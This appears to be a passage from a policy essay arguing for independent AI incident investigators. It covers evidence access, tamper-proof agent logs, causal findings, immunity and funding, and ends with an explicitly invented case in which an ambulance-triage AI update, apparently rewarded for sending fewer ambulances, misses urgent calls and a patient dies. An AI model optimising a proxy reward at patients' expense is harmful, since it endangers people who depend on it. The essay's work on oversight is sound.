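Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, has proposed something closer to an accident board for Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts some companies from rules while they test new products. Under her proposal, officials would investigate incidents with developers and industry experts, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* (April 2026). They would look for root causes rather than violations, and the exempted companies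 would pledge to publish the findings.

The pledge is a good idea because Utah can offer something in return. But the plan covers only companies that want an exemption, and a developer would help explain its own failure. Sipics told StateScoop that federal oversight of this kind was "a ways off".

The American Enterprise Institute's report argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable objection to telling companies how to build their models, but it applies much less to an investigator, who would write no such rules and could help lawmakers avoid bad ones.

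### Getting the evidence

**Logs and models.** Investigators should have a legal right to a company's logs, staff and models. Wijk and colleagues had no such right and depended on what OpenAI gave them. Investigators should also draw their own random samples. Their powers should cover internal tests and incidents in which nobody was hurt, because otherwise they could not have investigated the break-in or the false tip.

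Investigators would have to act quickly, because a company can replace a model or delete its logs within days. Article 73 usefully requires a company to tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about causes. According to Freshfields, the draft guidance lists overwriting data and modifying log files as examples. A company should still be free to fix a dangerous system at once if it first saves a copy of the old model with its instructions and tools.

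Some evidence exists only if someone requires it to be recorded in advance. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driving system, the NTSB called for cars to record crash data and send automatic notifications. AI companies could similarly log everything their agents do on other people's systems, in a record the agents cannot edit. A rule requiring companies to promptly notify the owner of any system their agents misuse would have spared the Philadelphia police much of their wait.

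**Comparison groups.** Where possible, investigators should compare the people or systems that were harmed with similar ones that were not. The Poor Law commissioners could have done this by adding a question about threshing machines. An AI investigator could compare offices that installed an update with offices that did not, or run the old and new versions on the same tasks.

To compare how often AI systems fail, an investigator needs records of uneventful cases as well as failures, but incident databases contain only failures. If one company's chatbot appears in twice as many reports as another's, it may have twice as many users.

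### Writing the findings

**An investigator should set out each step from the earliest cause to the harm and say how confident it is in each link.** The weavers' committee of 1835 gave five causes without explaining how they were connected. Doubts about each link also add up. If a chain has four links, and each is 90 percent likely when the one before it holds, the whole chain is only about 66 percent likely (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a report could sound almost certain at every step and still have a one in three chance of being wrong somewhere.

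These percentages would often be rough judgements, and lawyers would certainly quote them. But "probable" is also a rough judgement, and two readers may understand it very differently.

**Causes before remedies.** Investigators should finish and date their causal findings before anyone drafts recommendations. Maxwell's allies had chosen their remedy before their committee met. A dated document would make it harder to adjust the causes to suit a favourite remedy, though investigators would still have favourites. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, so that investigators could issue urgent recommendations as the NTSB did about the helicopter route.

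**Each remedy needs a mechanism.** Each recommendation should name the causal link it is meant to break and predict what will change. If Muggeridge had had to do this, it would have been obvious that his remedies did not address frame rent. A remedy that breaks no causal link may still be worth having, as Gillon argued for the minimum wage, provided the investigator says that it only offers relief.

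Members who disagree should be able to publish their reasons and say which causal link they doubt. The list of causes from the weavers' committee hid how much its members disagreed about the power loom. Published dissent may make a report easier to attack, but it also shows later investigators what to check.

### After the report

**Scheduled review.** An AI investigator should review each report after a year, or sooner if the company replaces the model. Nobody had the job of revising the findings of the weavers' commission as the power loom improved. If the recommendations included predictions, reviewers would know what to measure. Reviewers should also be able to say the original finding was wrong, which will be easier if they did not write it.

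**Tracking.** Victorian inspectors recommended automatic brakes for twelve years before Parliament made them compulsory. An investigator cannot force a company or a legislature to act, but it can number its recommendations, require a public answer within, say, 90 days, and publish what each recipient has done. It should count a recommendation as carried out only after checking the result, because a company may install a monitoring system and never read the alerts.

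### Immunity, secrecy and money

Engineers will say less to an investigator if somebody can later use their words to sue their employer, as California did with OpenAI's own disclosures. In Europe, the AI Office can both question a company and fine it. But complete immunity for companies would be unfair to people who were harmed, and would reward companies for confessing early.

The best compromise is to protect what people tell the investigator without shielding them from liability for what they did. Courts could not use the investigator's report or interviews as evidence of liability, but they could still demand the original logs and emails and question witnesses themselves. Anyone who lied to investigators or destroyed evidence would lose the protection. These limits would make it harder for victims without much money to build a case, so the investigator should publish the factual evidence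 separately from its conclusions, as the NTSB does in its public dockets.

Publishing a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker, so California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. This protects companies and the public from some dangers, but also prevents other developers from learning what went wrong. SB 53 has a better rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. They may remove sensitive passages, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could follow the same rule, as long as it decides what to remove and does not leave that to the company, as Wijk and colleagues had to.

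Companies should pay for the investigator, since otherwise taxpayers would pay to examine some very wealthy businesses. New York will charge each large developer a share of the cost of running its new office, whatever the office finds. This is much better than charging for each investigation, which would let a company threaten to take its business elsewhere. The EU's arrangement is more worrying, because the AI Office can reclaim the costs of supervising a company only if it finds that the company has broken the rules. The sums may be too small to influence anyone, but an investigator should not have a financial incentive to find violations.

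The investigator should not be part of a regulator either, because it may have to criticise one, as the NTSB criticised the FAA. An investigator inside California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, might have to report that the office had ignored a warning.

### Why there should be two bodies

A good argument for having a single body investigate both break-ins and lost jobs is that events in one area can cause harm in the other. For example, a company might replace its night staff with AI and then have an accident because nobody was watching.

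But the two jobs have little in common from day to day. A break-in has a date, a victim and a set of logs, and investigators need to secure the evidence within hours. Translators' pay can fall without a single date or an incident report, so somebody has to notice the fall in years of statistics and then compare thousands of people. That work requires economists and regular data from every large employer on pay, staffing and use of AI. Investigators don't need the right to seize a model for it, and witnesses need little immunity.

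The stronger reason for separating them is that emergencies would push the slow work aside. Ministers and journalists would demand answers about the latest break-in, and nobody would notice if a study of young graduates came out two years late. Something like this happened on Britain's railways, where inspectors investigated train crashes for decades before they could look into the deaths of railway staff.

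It would be better to have one investigator for accidents and another for the labour market. Each should have to refer cases to the other, and they should share a record of which organisations use which AI systems. Both could follow the same rules for writing findings, but the labour-market investigator would rely much more on comparison groups.

### An invented case

Suppose that in March 2029 a man in a European city calls for an ambulance with chest pain. An AI system rates his call as not urgent. The ambulance takes 41 minutes to arrive, compared with the usual 12 for an urgent call, and he dies. This case and everything that follows are invented.

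A hospital doctor reports the death to the accident investigator two days later. The developer has ten days to report a death under Article 73 and has not yet done so. That afternoon the investigator orders the developer and the ambulance service to save the model, its instructions, the recorded calls and the logs. The investigator also learns that eight of the service's twelve control rooms, including the one that took the call, had installed an update on 1 February.

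Investigators play the man's call to the older version twenty times, because its answers vary slightly, and it ranks the call as urgent nineteen times. On the tenth day they issue an urgent recommendation to go back to the older version, and the service does so that night. They can see that the update was dangerous even though they do not yet know why it was worse.

They then look at every call for which a hospital later confirmed a life-threatening condition and count how many the system had ranked as not urgent.

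| Control rooms | Missed per 1,000 before 1 February | Missed per 1,000 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that installed the update | 10 | 24 | +14 |
| Four that kept the older version | 11 | 13 | +2 |

The system also missed a slightly larger share of calls in the rooms that kept the older version, perhaps because winter illnesses made calls harder to judge. Subtracting that increase leaves about 12 extra missed calls per 1,000 that the update probably caused. The eight rooms with the update had volunteered for it, so they might have differed from the others. To check, investigators run both versions on the 10,000 serious calls that those eight rooms received after 1 February. The update misses 240 and the older version misses 125, a difference of 11.5 per 1,000, which is close to the first estimate.

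One possible reason, based on the training records, is that the developer had rewarded the new version for sending fewer unnecessary ambulances. Investigators also find that five of the twelve rooms, including the one that took the man's call, had stopped employing a nurse at night to check calls ranked as not urgent. Managers had thought the system was reliable enough without one.

On the 75th day the investigator's five members sign and date their causal findings.

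| Link | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward made the update miss more serious calls | training records | 65 percent |
| The older version would have ranked this call as urgent | 19 of 20 replays | 95 percent |
| A night nurse would have corrected the ranking | nurses in other rooms corrected 70 percent of such errors | 70 percent |
| A prompt ambulance would have saved the man | hospital records and two heart specialists | 60 percent |

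Without the update, the man would have had about a 57 percent chance of surviving (0.95 × 0.60). With the update and a night nurse, he would have had about a 42 percent chance (0.70 × 0.60). Either safeguard could have saved him, so these figures are not shares of the blame. The report states that the causal chain from the reward to his death is much less certain, at 37 percent (0.65 × 0.95 × 0.60).

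One member dissents from the finding about the reward. The developer had changed both the reward and the training data, and she thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that the reward was responsible. The other members cannot rule out that she is right, because the developer has not trained a version with only one of the two changes.

Different staff then write three recommendations. The developer should test every update on old emergency calls and withhold any that misses more of the serious calls than the version it would replace. This should keep missed calls near 12 per 1,000, and the dissenting member supports it because it would work whether the reward or the data was at fault. The ambulance service should hire night nurses again for the five rooms without them, which should correct about 70 percent of the remaining errors. It should also introduce each update in half of its rooms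 first, so that the next investigator has a comparison group.

The investigator publishes the report on the 120th day, with the dissent and the evidence behind both tables. It leaves out the man's name and the recordings of other callers, and says so. The developer accepts its recommendation within a month. The ambulance service agrees to introduce updates in stages but says it cannot afford all five nurses.

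A year later, reviewers who did not work on the case find that the system misses 12 serious calls per 1,000, as predicted. Three of the five rooms have hired nurses, who correct only half of the errors, probably because the rooms that had kept their nurses were already better run. The reviewers therefore lower the man's estimated chance of surviving with a nurse on duty from 42 to 30 percent. They leave the recommendation open for the other two rooms.
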